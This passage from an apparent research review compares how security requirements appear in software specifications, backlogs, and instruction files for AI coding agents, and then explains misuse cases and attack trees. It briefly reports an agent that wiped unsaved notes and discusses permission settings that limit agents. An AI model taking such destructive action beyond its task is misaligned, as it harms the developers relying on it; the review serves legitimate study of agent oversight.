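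The phone specification's writers had tried to deal with this problem by adding a separate section on performance. Some requirements on the FM radio are therefore in the radio section and others are in the performance section, so nobody can easily see them all together. The shop would face the same choice about where to put its ownership rule, which applies to order pages, invoices, exports and refunds. The phone specification also contains no misuse cases, despite the attention researchers have given them.

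The results differ from the interviews in *Tailoring Stakeholder Interests to Task-Oriented Functional Requirements*, whose participants said that their companies define security more precisely than performance. Both could be right, since the companies were different. However, although the interviewers asked specifically about quantitative measures, a security expert thinking of a requirement on certificates could honestly call it precise even if it contained no number. Berntsson Svensson and colleagues acknowledge that one phone specification cannot show what is typical.

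### User stories and issue trackers

Many teams now write their requirements as user stories and keep them in a backlog, a list of work still to do. *What Quality Attributes Can We Find in Product Backlogs?* (Galster, Gilson and Georis, 2019) provides some evidence that user stories have room for quality requirements such as security. Two researchers read 1,675 stories from 22 public backlogs and noted up to two qualities that each story touched on. They found security in 19 of the backlogs and performance in only eight.

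However, the study defined security broadly. One story in the backlog of an app for summer camps says that a parent wants to create an account in order to sign up children. Galster and colleagues labelled it as security, although they say it has no obvious reference to security. A login fits easily into the form "as a parent, I want to", because it is something a parent does. Keeping other parents from seeing a child's address is harder to write as a story. The 19 backlogs are therefore good evidence that user stories include security features, but much weaker evidence that they include protections like this one. The study also left out acceptance criteria, the conditions a finished story has to meet, where a team might have put the stricter rules.

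Van Can and Dalpiaz, in *Requirements Information in Backlog Items* (2024), examined 1,636 backlog items from 14 projects, half of them open source and half from one software company. The most common requirements were for functions that users experience directly. Items describing these functions often included quality requirements too, sometimes in a single word. In a story that begins "As a user, I want to quickly filter my tags", "quickly" is the whole performance requirement. The study doesn't count security requirements separately, but it suggests that a search for items labelled "security" or "performance" would miss many such requirements. Even the labels that distinguish requirements from tasks were unreliable, since on average more than 30% of the items labelled as requirements contained none.

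A backlog may also be only part of the record. For *Documentation of quality requirements in agile software development*, Behutiye, Seppänen and colleagues (2020) interviewed fifteen practitioners at four companies. One company kept its quality requirements in several requirements tools, a bug tracker, multiple backlogs and, in some teams, sticky notes, and it followed additional standards for security and performance. It also had a separate backlog for improvements, and carrying these out depended on the team in charge pushing them into the main one. A researcher who had seen only the main backlog would have reported some requirements as missing that were recorded elsewhere. Van Can and Dalpiaz add that developers sometimes discover a need while they are programming and never record it. Written records also leave out anything an owner tells a developer only in conversation.

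Public issue trackers, where users and developers report problems and ask for changes, are easier to study in bulk. For *An Empirical Study of Security Issues Posted in Open Source Projects*, Zahedi, Ali Babar and Treude (2018) randomly sampled GitHub repositories and found that about 3% of the issues concerned security. Most of those were about identity management, which includes login, or cryptography. Login was also prominent in the Swedish specifications, but encryption was rare there. People often file issues when they are already stuck, and cryptography is easy to get stuck on, so its prominence in issue trackers is weak evidence of what people would ask for in advance.

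*GitReq* (Kamal, Kabir and Islam, 2026) is a newer collection of 6,302 requirements from GitHub issues, of which 26.1% concern security and 23.9% performance. These percentages do not indicate how often developers write about security, so they do not contradict the low figure. Kamal and colleagues attribute the high shares to developers' interest in these subjects, but the way they built the collection is a better explanation. They searched for each quality separately, by label and keyword. When their first search for availability found only seven issues, they widened it, and availability now makes up 11.7% of the collection. Functional requirements make up 8.4%, because strict filters and later checks reduced 25,034 candidates to 531. The collection is useful for its intended purpose, training and testing software that classifies requirements.

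### How common security is among single requirements

Security is common in these studies when counted by document but rare when counted by individual requirement. All eleven Swedish specifications contain it, as do 19 of 22 backlogs. In the phone specification, 93 of the 2,178 requirements (4.3%) are quality requirements on security. For the companies that Eckhardt and colleagues studied, security requirements labelled non-functional make up roughly 3.7% of everything in the specifications. This figure excludes any security requirements among the functional ones. Zahedi and colleagues found a similar share, 3%, in issue trackers. The agreement between such different sources could be chance, but roughly one statement in 25 or 30 is a reasonable first estimate.

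If 4% of statements concern security and each statement is an independent draw, the length of a document largely determines whether it mentions security at all. A specification with 2,178 requirements would be practically certain to mention it. The probability would be 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%, for an instruction file with 20 instructions, and about 34% for one with ten. An instruction file could therefore omit security even if its author writes about it as often as specification writers do.

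In practice, security statements cluster where somebody knows or cares about the subject, so they are not independent. If a few authors write most of the security instructions, more of the other files will have none, and the share of files that mention security should be lower than this calculation suggests. A fair comparison with specifications therefore needs the share of individual instructions as well as the share of files. Voria and colleagues' figure of 1.4% is a share of instructions and is well below 4%, but they counted only explicit, actionable statements, and the studies of specifications did not apply that filter.

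## What instruction files in public repositories say about security

Instruction files are easier to collect than specifications because developers publish thousands of them alongside their code. Several research groups have measured how often security appears in them, and their figures range from 2% to 42%, mostly because each group counted different things.

### One file in seven

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues began with a list of repositories that coding agents had contributed to. They kept the 8,370 with at least five stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), which excludes most toy projects, and searched the top-level folder of each for instruction files. They found 2,303 files in 1,925 repositories. Of the files, 922 were for Claude Code, 694 for Codex and 687 for GitHub Copilot.

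The study's figures on content come from a random sample of 332 of these files. To build categories, the researchers gave section headings from the Claude Code files to three language models, which suggested labels, and then reduced 61 labels to 16 by hand. Two researchers separately read every file in the sample and gave it each label that applied. They agreed on about 80% of the labels, and a third researcher settled the rest.

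Testing appeared in 75.9% of the files, implementation details such as code style in 70.8%, architecture in 68.1%, and building and running the program in 63.0%. Security appeared in 14.8% (49 files) and performance in 14.5% (48 files). With a sample of this size, the true share for security could be from about 11% to 19%, so the one-file difference is too small to show that security is covered more often than performance.

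A file with one sentence on security counts as much as a file with a long section. The paper's example is a long section from Hypha, a project whose users work in separate workspaces. By default, a service there is "only accessible to clients within the same workspace", and the file describes how a developer can open it to others. This is a domain-specific security requirement, like the shop's rule about orders, and its author wrote it down clearly.

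It is hard to decide which files should be labelled as security. When Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 label the same 332 files, it found 98% of those that people had labelled as security, but people had given that label to only 60% of the files it picked. The model therefore labelled about 80 files as security, or 24% of the sample, compared with the one in seven that people labelled. The 29.9% that Shanto and colleagues found may likewise reflect a broader definition of security as well as a newer sample.

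Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also warn that a file without security instructions does not show that its developers neglect security. The developers may rely on code review or automatic scanners, or add the instructions later.

### Counting instructions instead of files

Three other studies counted smaller units. All three include Cursor, a code editor built around a language model.

Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, collected 12,110 files in Cursor's original format from 11,427 repositories. They used the whole collection to study size and history, but read the contents of only 65 files, including 14 in a newer format. About 2.5% of the passages they classified concerned security practices and another 1.9% concerned access control, 4.4% in total. A table in the same paper puts access control at 1.0%, which would lower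 the total to 3.5%. They caution that the 65 files do not represent the full collection.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, split 325 files from 83 projects into 7,310 rules and classed 290 of them (3.97%) as security practices. Jiang and Nam (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, used a language model to label each line of the Cursor rules in 401 repositories, after comparing its labels with their own on 30 of the repositories. Security appeared in 34% of the repositories but only 2% of the lines, while performance appeared in 43% of the repositories and 3% of the lines.

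Security made up roughly 3% to 4% of single statements in the studies of specifications and issue trackers. Two of these three studies of instruction files found about the same share, and the third found half that. Voria and colleagues applied a stricter filter and found an even lower share, 1.4%. The definitions differ too much for an exact comparison, but there is little sign here that developers write about security much less often for agents than earlier authors did for human teams.

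Mentions of security are also concentrated in a minority of repositories. If 2% of lines concerned security and were spread at random, a repository with 50 lines of rules would have a 64% chance of containing at least one. The repositories that Jiang and Nam studied had between four and five rule files on average, and the files averaged 463 lines each, although a few very long ones raise that average. Yet only 34% of the repositories mentioned security. The Swedish specifications had a similar pattern of local heroes. However, nobody has checked whether the people who wrote the security lines know more about security or have more to protect.

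### What the security lines say

Sun and colleagues describe four kinds of security guidance:

- Some lines name a defence, such as "Use Laravel's prepared statements to prevent SQL injection", which stops text typed by a user from running as a database command.
- Others ask the agent to validate or clean whatever data comes in.
- Others say where to store sensitive data.
- The rest are reminders with no particular action attached, such as "Security best practices are followed".

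Their access control examples are often nearly as general as the reminders. One reads "Implement proper authentication and authorization", which doesn't specify who may open an order in the shop.

Cai and colleagues place some instructions that matter for security in other categories. Their example of environment configuration is "Use environment variables for all API keys and configuration", although its most obvious benefit is keeping keys out of the code. Their example of business logic requires users to verify an email address before their account becomes active. A rule about who may see an order could easily be classified as business logic too. Counts of "security" instructions may therefore miss the domain-specific requirements that are hardest for an agent to guess.

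The performance instructions are vague, even though performance can be measured. Jiang and Nam's example is "Cache expensive operations", and the examples in the other studies also recommend techniques. None of these examples gives a response time, whereas 82% of the efficiency requirements in the mobile-phone specification contained a number.

Instruction files can also introduce security problems. Sun and colleagues classed about 1.5% of the coded passages as possible risks, such as private file paths and links to internal documents. One file described a secret key, used to sign login tokens, that "Defaults to 'banana' if not provided".

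### Security rules in 481 CLAUDE.md files

Yan (2026) asked in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* how many written security rules Claude Code could enforce through its own settings. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files in August 2026. A program split them into lines and sentences and kept the 4,661 that contained words such as "must", "never", "only" or "do not". A language model then judged that ignoring 870 of these, from 201 of the files (42%), could cause a security or privacy harm.

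The search for rule words missed some security rules. A security practitioner read 50 complete files and found 95 rules, of which the search had caught 63 (66.3%). Many of the missed rules were plain statements without words like "must" or "never", such as a description of how something works. The language model also missed about a third of the security rules in the segments it judged, based on a sample of 180 that two practitioners labeled. About 11% of the segments it marked as security rules were not. The true number of rules in these files is therefore probably well above 870.

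The model sorted the 870 segments into six groups:

| Kind of rule | Segments | Example from the files |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization or approval | 290 | "one service module must never use another's database layer" |
| Destructive commands | 248 | "commit and push only when asked" |
| Secrets and credentials | 140 | "do not run rails credentials" |
| Personal data | 54 | "never log passwords, tokens, IBAN, or customer location" |
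| Network access | 34 | "programs must execute fully offline once validated" |
| Other | 104 | "do not use eval() or assign directly to document.cookie" |

These numbers are rough. A practitioner sorted a sample without seeing the model's choices, and the two sets of choices matched about 57% of the time, after weighting. They often differed on whether a rule concerned authorization or a destructive command.

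Claude Code lets a developer block a command outright or require approval before it runs. Such a setting can enforce the ban on "rails credentials", a command that handles an application's stored secrets, but not "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the settings can recognise a command or a file path but do not check a commit's contents. Yan estimates that a setting could fully cover 4.4% of the rules, which matches Sun and colleagues' 4.4% only by coincidence. The estimate rises to 14.3% when it includes settings that cover the right command but would also block legitimate uses, and the model's own count was 16.6%.

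The shop's line "Every order query filters by the logged-in customer" would have no matching setting either, because permission rules cannot interpret queries. A team can enforce such a rule with a test or a scanner, but otherwise the rule works only if the model follows it. Yan did not examine whether these teams had such checks.

### Why the figures do not contradict each other

The figures of 14.8%, 4.4% and 870 out of 4,661 all describe security in instruction files, but each is a share of something different:

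| Study | What the researchers counted | Share about security |
|---|---|---|
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Files (332) | 14.8% |
| Jiang and Nam | Repositories (401) | 34% |
| Yan | Files (481) | 42% |
| Jiang and Nam | Lines | 2% |
| Cai and colleagues | Single rules (7,310) | 4.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | Coded passages in 65 files | 4.4% |
| Yan | Segments with a rule word (4,661) | 18.7% |

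The same set of files can produce all three kinds of figure. Suppose 100 files have 20 instructions each, or 2,000 in total. Fifteen of the files mention security, and each of those has six instructions about it. Security is then in 15% of the files but makes up only 90 of the 2,000 instructions, or 4.5%.

Now suppose a researcher keeps only instructions that contain a word such as "must" or "never". This removes most lines on layout or build commands and leaves 320 instructions. People tend to use strong words for security, so 60 of the 90 security instructions remain. Security now makes up 60 of the 320, or 18.75%, although the files haven't changed. Yan's 18.7% is a share of this kind, not the share of all instructions.

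Security is in 42% of Yan's files but only 14.8% of the files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read, and this arithmetic doesn't explain the difference. Part of the reason is that the samples differ. When Yan applied the same method to 701 CLAUDE.md files from the older collection, the model marked 773 segments, or 1.1 per file, compared with 1.8 per file in the newer one. The definitions also differ. Yan counted any instruction whose violation could do harm, including "commit and push only when asked", which a researcher sorting files by topic would more naturally put under development process.

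### Rules for the product and rules for the agent

"Commit and push only when asked" is a conduct rule, which limits what the agent may do while it works. "Every order query filters by the logged-in customer" is a product rule, which describes the software the agent is supposed to produce. An agent could follow either kind of rule while breaking the other. For example, it might write order pages that are properly protected and then delete the live order database during cleanup.

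Some rules are hard to classify. "Never commit secrets" restricts what the agent does, but following it also keeps passwords out of the product's code. The rule against logging passwords and customer locations probably concerns the program the agent writes, but it could equally apply to what the agent prints while working.

None of these studies counts conduct rules and product rules separately, but Yan's groups allow a rough guess. If nearly all 248 segments on destructive commands are conduct rules, conduct makes up at least a quarter of the 870. The actual share is probably higher, because the groups on approval and on secrets also contain conduct rules. By contrast, the security examples in Sun and colleagues and in Jiang and Nam are almost all product rules. Both of these studies, and the one by Cai and colleagues, have separate categories for instructions about the assistant's behaviour,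 so their figures of 2% to 4.4% are fairer to compare with specifications.

The older research did not predict conduct rules because specifications did not give human developers such rules. A company that hires a developer uses access rights, contracts and supervision to limit the damage that person can do, and it assumes the developer knows not to delete customer records. When specifications did include requirements about the working process, researchers often excluded them. Such requirements made up most of the 56 that Eckhardt and colleagues excluded. An agent can run commands with much of the developer's own access, so developers have a reason to write down rules they would never have given a colleague.

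A rise in the number of security instructions would not necessarily mean that agents are given more of an application's security requirements. If developers added ten conduct rules to every file next year, the share of files mentioning security would rise to 100%, but the files would still omit the requirement that the warehouse may see an address but not the payment details.

### How the six predictions fare

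**Security will be rarer than building and testing.** This prediction holds by a wide margin. In the sample that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues coded, about five times as many files covered testing as security. The result fits the older finding that functions come first, but the reason could simply be that an agent needs the test command every day.

**Authors will cover the security topics they already work with.** The interviews suggested that login would be the most common topic, with input validation and logging some way behind. Login and permissions are common in Sun and colleagues' examples, but so is input validation, which appeared only once in the table for the Swedish specifications. Nobody has published a count by topic that would settle the order.

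A count of security instructions might not be a good measure of what the developers who wrote the files know. In a survey of 99 developers by Cai and colleagues, which allowed multiple answers, 71 said they have AI generate rules and then refine them, and 38 said they copy rules from other projects or templates. A line about SQL injection may therefore be there because the model or template usually includes one.

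The same problem affects the two main explanations for omission, that people leave out what is obvious and that they leave out what they do not know. Advice such as "validate all input data" is evidence against the first explanation, and the domain-specific rules in Hypha's file are evidence against the second. Each explanation may hold for some authors. General advice is the easiest kind for a model to generate, so its presence is weak evidence against the idea that people omit the obvious.

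**Lines about security will name features more often than checks.** The published examples fit this prediction. They are instructions to use a login library, validate input or avoid a dangerous function, and none is an instruction to test that one customer cannot read another's data. But researchers choose examples to illustrate categories, and no study has counted how many lines name features and how many name checks. An instruction to run a security scanner could be filed under testing or workflow instead of security. Conduct rules such as "ask before deleting" also complicate the prediction, because they are neither features nor checks.

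The only available numbers are evidence against the prediction that the wording will be vague, although some lines certainly are. Yan also used the model to classify whether a program could enforce the rule in each of the 870 segments. By its classification, 144 rules matched an existing setting and a developer could write code to check another 446, so about two-thirds were exact enough for a program to check. Of the rest, 181 (21% of the total) needed open-ended judgment and 99 depended on information that Claude Code cannot see.

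Yan calls these reasons exploratory because no person verified them, and the model's count of 144 is known to be too high. The method is also more likely to find exact rules than vague ones, since a search for "must" and "never" will catch "never run this command" but miss "security best practices are followed". The prediction therefore looks doubtful for conduct rules, which often name a command, and is still unsettled for product rules.

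These studies do not test the prediction that regulated projects will have more security instructions, and more exact ones, because they do not cover regulated projects as a group or companies' private code. They sample public repositories, many of them small. In Sun and colleagues' collection, a single person maintained 68.5% of the repositories, and half had 29 commits or fewer. In Yan's collection, 58% had no stars. Jiang and Nam's repositories are closer to professional software, since organisations own 73% of them, but a popular open-source library is still a poor substitute for a bank's payment system. To test the prediction, researchers would need access to private instruction files, just as they once needed access to private specifications.

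The evidence conflicts on whether developers add most security rules after something goes wrong. In Cai and colleagues' survey, 78% of developers said they change rules to correct the AI's errors, and 48% said they add rules only when the AI makes a mistake. But when the researchers classified 511 recorded changes by reason, only 32 (6.3%) were corrections. Most extended the rules to new parts of a project or supplied background information.

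Both results could be accurate. A developer who sees the agent put a file in the wrong folder might add a description of the folders, which would look like background information in the record. Only 99 of the 2,140 people who received the invitation responded, and they may care more about their rules than most developers do.

The recorded changes to security rules are evidence against the prediction. Cai and colleagues found that only about 21 of the 290 security rules had changed, and 13 of those changes were deletions. At most eight were later additions, so most security rules in these projects seem to have been there from the start. But the projects were young, and 60% had fewer than 50 commits, so they may not have had time for many incidents.

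Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that 67.3% of the 12,110 files they studied never changed after they were created, so any security rule in those files dates from the first version. About 41% of the files with known dates appeared within a day of the repository's creation, usually in a commit with more than ten other files. This looks more like setting up a project from a template than learning from a failure.

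Files for Claude Code and similar agents grow much more. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories and found that the number of instructions in a file rose by 226% over its recorded history. In a file that grew that much, at least two-thirds of the final instructions were added after the first version, whatever their subject. To confirm the prediction, a researcher would therefore have to show that security rules were added later than other rules or after an incident, not just that they were added late.

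Chakrabarti found that only 0.9% of instructions in these files come with a reason. Developers also seldom remove instructions one at a time, and 67% of deleted instructions disappeared in commits that removed at least three-quarters of a file. Chakrabarti argues that people keep old instructions because they no longer remember what each one was for. Without a recorded reason, a security rule written after a serious leak would look the same as one copied from a template, and the next rewrite could remove both.

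Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined 100 later edits to instruction files by hand and found that 66 added instructions and 32 corrected existing ones. The corrections typically came more than two days after the previous edit. They take this as a sign that developers revise the files as new needs arise during ordinary work, rather than in sessions spent trying to make the agent obey. They did not separate the edits about security.

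One detailed record shows why incidents may leave few traces in instruction files. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) logged 118 failures by agents working on a private repository of personal notes and small scripts. Only 23 led to a new or changed written rule. Another 38 led to executable checks or other code, such as a script that blocks destructive commands, added after an agent wiped some unsaved notes. For the remaining 57, the only fix was to correct the affected document. Four of the failures involved secrets or privacy. One person's notes are very different from a shop, but a company could reasonably respond in the same way, and its worst incident would then not appear in its instruction file.

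### What developers ask for in prompts

A developer who leaves security out of the instruction file could still mention it in the prompt for a particular task. The few studies that looked for security instructions in prompts found very little.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), participants used GitHub Copilot to write code that they had been told would be judged on both function and security. Only seven participants mentioned security in their prompts, and five of them had copied the wording from the task description. The other two had rated their knowledge of security as high or very high. That fits the older finding that requirements are more detailed in areas where there is a local expert, but two people are too few to confirm it.

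*WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined real-world conversations with ChatGPT, including 48,391 with code, and found only six follow-up messages in which the user's aim was secure coding. Many of these conversations may have been about small scripts with nothing to protect, so the low count doesn't show that users neglected security. Still, such messages were far rarer than security instructions are in rule files.

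Prompts seem to match the interviews with practitioners better than instruction files do. A prompt resembles a user story because the developer describes a particular function they want. When writing an instruction file, the developer considers more generally what the agent should know, and a template or a model may suggest including security.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) provides some evidence about why developers omit security requirements. None of its participants included any in their first prompt for a coding task, yet they could describe security concerns when the researchers asked them directly, so ignorance does not explain the omission, at least for these developers.

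## Misuse cases: the method and its tests with people

People who can describe security concerns when asked, but otherwise leave them out, may need a routine that makes them ask themselves. Writing misuse cases is one such routine. A misuse case describes, from the attacker's side, a sequence of actions that the system should not allow.

### From use cases to misuse cases

Many teams describe a system through use cases. A use case is a sequence of actions that gives a user something of value, such as ordering goods. The team can write it as text or draw it as an oval connected to a stick figure for the person who starts it. Like user stories, use cases have no obvious place to record what should never happen.

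In 1999 John McDermott and Chris Fox used the same notation to describe attacks, which they called abuse cases. They kept these in separate models, as Røstad recounts in *An extended misuse case notation*. In 2000 Sindre and Opdahl published a notation that shows use and misuse in one diagram, with the hostile ovals and figures in inverted colours. They built on it in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases* (2001), which defines a misuse case as a completed sequence of actions that results in loss for the organisation or another stakeholder. A 2005 journal article describes the method more fully. *Initial Industrial Experience of Misuse Cases* treats "abuse case" as essentially a synonym for "misuse case".

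Putting use cases and misuse cases in one diagram is useful because attackers often rely on a system's normal functions. In Sindre and Opdahl's online shop example, a crook can carry out the misuse case "flood system" largely with functions the shop offers to everybody. A team that drew attacks in a separate diagram could miss this connection.

### The steps of the method

Sindre and Opdahl start with the ordinary use cases and ignore security, reasoning that a system must have functions before anyone can misuse them. For the shop in this report, the use cases might be "order goods", "view my orders" and "print an address label".

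Next, the team adds hostile actors and what they want, beginning with the likely threats. Sindre and Opdahl suggest naming these actors precisely, since "competitor" conveys a motive better than "crook". For the shop, these might be a card thief, a competitor who wants the customer list, and a customer who wants to know what the neighbours buy.

The team then looks for the ordinary functions that each misuse would rely on. The nosy customer needs only "view my orders" and a different order number in the web address. If a convenient function makes a dangerous misuse possible, the team may prefer to drop it rather than build the protection it would need. For example, a page where anybody can track a parcel by typing in an order number might not be worth building.

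The notation also has links for functions that prevent or detect a misuse, but Sindre and Opdahl advise against exploring these early because doing so draws the team into design. As a rough guideline, they treat the customer's wish to rule out a misuse as a requirement and how to prevent it as a design decision. Once the team has tentatively chosen its defences, it can repeat the analysis in more detail, because attackers will look for another way in.

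Røstad expands the method to seven steps and adds vulnerabilities and insiders to the things to look for. An insider is a misuser who also belongs to an authorised group. The main example is a hospital system that lets staff override the normal access rules in an emergency. The override has to be available at all times, so a curious employee can use it to read records without a medical reason. The shop's nosy customer is also an insider, with a valid account and password. Røstad's sixth step adds countermeasures to the diagram, which takes the team closer to design than Sindre and Opdahl recommend at this stage.

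### "Obtain password", field by field

A diagram contains little more than names, so most of the detail goes into a written template. Sindre and Opdahl adapted theirs from templates for ordinary use cases and demonstrated it on a misuse case called "obtain password". RIT's *Misuse Cases*, a set of course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology, goes through the same example. Its main fields, slightly simplified, are these:

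| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Summary | A crook reads messages on a compromised network, obtains a password for the shop and uses it. |
| Basic path | The crook breaks into a computer on the network and installs a program that copies passing traffic, searches the traffic for logins, collects likely pairs of names and passwords, and logs in with one. |
| Alternative paths | The crook already has full control of the computer, or intercepts the operator's telephone line or portable device. |
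| Capture points | The stolen password fails because it is out of date, or because the crook is at the wrong network address. |
| Preconditions | The shop has an operator account with extended powers, and the operator can log in over the network. |
| Assumption | The operator does log in that way. |
| Worst-case threat | The crook has the operator's powers for an unlimited time and is never caught. |
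| Prevention guarantee | The crook never gets the operator's powers. |
| Misuser profile | Highly skilled, possibly an administrator with criminal intent. |
| Stakeholders and threats | The shop could suffer sabotage and lose its customers' confidence. Customers could lose their privacy, or money if the crook finds their card numbers. |

A team can derive several security requirements from these fields. The most important, which follows from the prevention guarantee, is that nobody who reads the shop's network traffic may gain the operator's powers. This requirement does not mention passwords or encryption, so a designer can choose how to meet it.

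Part of the harm in the worst case is that nobody catches the crook. This suggests a requirement that the shop detect when an intruder has logged in as the operator and end the session.

Preconditions can also lead to requirements because, as Sindre and Opdahl point out, breaking a precondition prevents that particular misuse. If the owner decides that the operator must work at the shop's own computer, a password copied from the network would no longer be enough to get in. The template also has a field for related business rules. In the example, the operator has full privileges on the shop's software, the computer it runs on and other computers on the local network, so one stolen password gives access to all of them. A team that reads this might require separate accounts.

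The capture points, such as expiring passwords or restricting network addresses, are options that would become requirements only if somebody weighed the cost and risk and chose them.

The example exposes a second gap in the shop's password rule, because the crook logs in with a valid name and password. Someone who had written only that rule could think it was enough, but writing out the crook's four steps makes the gap hard to overlook.

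### Requirements in "negative space"

Sindre and Opdahl write that misuse cases capture requirements in "negative space", meaning that a team can record what should not be possible without deciding what will stop it. In an ordinary use case model, the team can express the worry about stolen passwords only by adding a function such as "encrypt message", which is already a design decision. Misuse cases thus offer an answer to Firesmith's complaint about naming a mechanism in place of a requirement.

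A misuse case also records the reason for a defence. Suppose a team chose a cheap, weak protection because an attack seemed unlikely, and somebody later publishes instructions for carrying it out. The team can use the misuse case to raise its estimate of the risk and find the parts of the design that depend on that estimate. Chakrabarti found that instruction files rarely record such reasons.

But a requirement stated as something that must never happen, such as "the crook never gets the operator's powers", is hard to test, which is why Haley and colleagues object to this form. Misuse cases are compatible with that objection if they are an intermediate step. The misuse case identifies the asset and the harm, and somebody then rewrites it as a constraint on a function, such as "an order page opens only for the account that placed the order and the staff who ship it". Without that rewrite,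 the builder would have a description of an attack but very little guidance on what to build.

A misuse case can also be too general to be useful. *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases*, by Torabi Dashti and Radomirović, describes "orphan" misuse cases, which largely ignore the system at hand and lead to vacuous countermeasures. "A hacker steals data", countered by "use strong security", would fit any shop, bank or hospital. It resembles the instruction-file line "Security best practices are followed", so the format alone doesn't prevent vagueness.

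### Attack trees and who finds more threats

Researchers have mostly tested misuse cases against attack trees, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999. An attack tree is a diagram that breaks one attack down into smaller parts. Gadyatskaya and Trujillo-Rasua's *New Directions in Attack Tree Research* describes the root as the attacker's main goal and the leaves as single steps. The two basic types of branch between them are AND, where the attacker must achieve everything below the branch, and OR, where any one item is enough.

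For the shop, the root could be "read another customer's order". Below it, an OR branch could contain "change the number in the web address", "steal a backup of the database" and "log in as that customer". The last has an AND branch, because the attacker needs both the customer's user name and the password. An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal, whereas a misuse case analysis starts from what the system does for its ordinary users.

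Opdahl and Sindre compared the two techniques in two experiments, one with 28 students and one with 35, reported in *Experimental Comparison of Attack Trees and Misuse Cases for Security Threat Identification* (2009). Each student worked alone on two tasks, using a different technique for each, and the researchers balanced the order of tasks and techniques so that practice would not favour either technique. They counted the threats each student found, sorted them by type, and used a questionnaire to collect students' opinions of the techniques.

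The students found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases. The difference was clearest in the first experiment, in which they had no use case diagram to start from. In the second, they were given one. Some of the disadvantage of misuse cases may therefore come from the effort of first describing what the system is for. That would matter less for an instruction file, because the repository is usually years old by then and the developer already knows what it does.

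The students' opinions of the two techniques were similar, and those who preferred a technique did not do better with it. The many evaluations that rely on asking people whether a method helped may therefore be misleading.

*Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (Karpati, Redda and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison with practitioners at their workplaces. Sindre and Opdahl were again co-authors. The practitioners also tended to find more threats with attack trees, but misuse cases tended to lead them to threats from earlier stages of development. Karpati and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

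In the study with practitioners, the difference in the number of threats was not statistically significant, according to Mbaka and Tuma (2024) in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation*. The result points the same way as the student experiments, but would not be convincing without them. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) sums up both studies as finding that attack trees allow "better analysis", which a count of threats can't establish. However, Sindre and Opdahl invented misuse cases, so bias towards their own method cannot explain a result that favours attack trees.

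The finding about earlier stages may be the more useful one here. A tracking page that shows any order to anyone who types in its number is a mistake in deciding what the shop should do, while a database query without an ownership check is a mistake in the code. Somebody who begins with the shop's functions seems more likely to notice the problem with the tracking page, which a scanner that looks for faulty code isn't designed to detect. Domain-specific requirements, such as what warehouse staff may see, also come from decisions about functions.

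Misuse cases and attack trees can be combined fairly easily. *Combining Misuse Cases with Attack Trees and Security Activity Models* proposes using misuse cases for the overview and an attack tree for the details of each threat. Røstad also treats the misuse case diagram as a starting point for attack trees.

### One company and 31 web shops

In *Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases*, a master's thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), Mæhre (2005) introduced the method to one software team and studied the result through workshops and interviews. The method proved easy to learn and use, and gave good results for the time spent. This is some evidence that working teams would be willing to use misuse cases. But the study covered only one team and had no comparison group, much of the evidence is the team's own opinion, and Sindre supervised the thesis.

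*An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* (Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues, 2019) gives more detail about what people produce. A bow-tie diagram has one unwanted event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left are meant to prevent the event, and those on the right to limit the damage. Safety engineers have used these diagrams for decades, and Meland and colleagues tested whether they also work for security.

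About 30 graduate students, mostly in groups of two or three, spent around half an hour drawing bow-tie diagrams about cheating in a digital exam and handed in 13. Three security experts did the same task separately. For comparison, the researchers used 31 misuse case models that roughly 62 students had drawn in pairs in three earlier years of the same course. Those students had also had about half an hour, with pen and paper and a printed use case diagram of a web shop that sold digital goods. The three experts drew misuse cases for this shop as well.

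The students' web-shop models contained 48 distinct misuses. Malicious code hidden in the goods was the most common, in 22 of the 31 models, followed by disrupting the service and phishing (13 each) and injecting database commands or other code (12). Ten models had an attacker writing false reviews, a threat specific to this kind of business. The experts identified 18 distinct misuses, and the students as a group found 17 of them. They missed only using the sign-up page to discover which user names exist.

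Injection attacks received much better coverage here than in the Swedish specifications, which hardly mentioned input validation. Misuse cases may explain part of this difference, but the course is an obvious alternative explanation, since its lectures covered a well-known list of the ten most serious web security risks. Swedish local officials writing tenders in 2004 had probably had no similar training.

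The printed diagram included personal data and order histories among the things of value, but "read another customer's orders" is not among the 20 most common misuses, a possible omission that is relevant to the shop in this report. Nine models had the broad "information theft", which may cover it, and six had an attacker changing or deleting another customer's profile. Although the pairs had half an hour to imagine attacks on a shop, few or none seem to have explicitly listed a customer reading someone else's orders.

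The students also wrote far more about attacks than about defences. Only five countermeasures appeared in more than one model, and the most common, encrypting network traffic, appeared in eight. Twenty-four models marked no functions as vulnerable. The experts did considerably more of both. Leaving out countermeasures at this stage follows Sindre and Opdahl's guideline, but somebody with more experience may have to turn the list of 48 misuses into requirements.

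The students' bow-ties had a different gap, with 41 preventive barriers but only six that would limit the damage afterwards. The experts' three diagrams contained 16 and six. A bow-tie also covers only one unwanted event, while a misuse case diagram can contain many. Meland and colleagues consider the two techniques complementary. Their numbers do not show which works better, because the students analysed an exam with one and a shop with the other, in different years and with different tools.

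### Threats found are not attacks prevented

All these studies measured what people wrote or drew, what they thought of the method, or both. None had anyone build the software and then attack it. The same is true of *Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability* (2025), which had 38 bachelor students work with three other kinds of threat diagram, then analysed the diagrams and the students' answers to a questionnaire.

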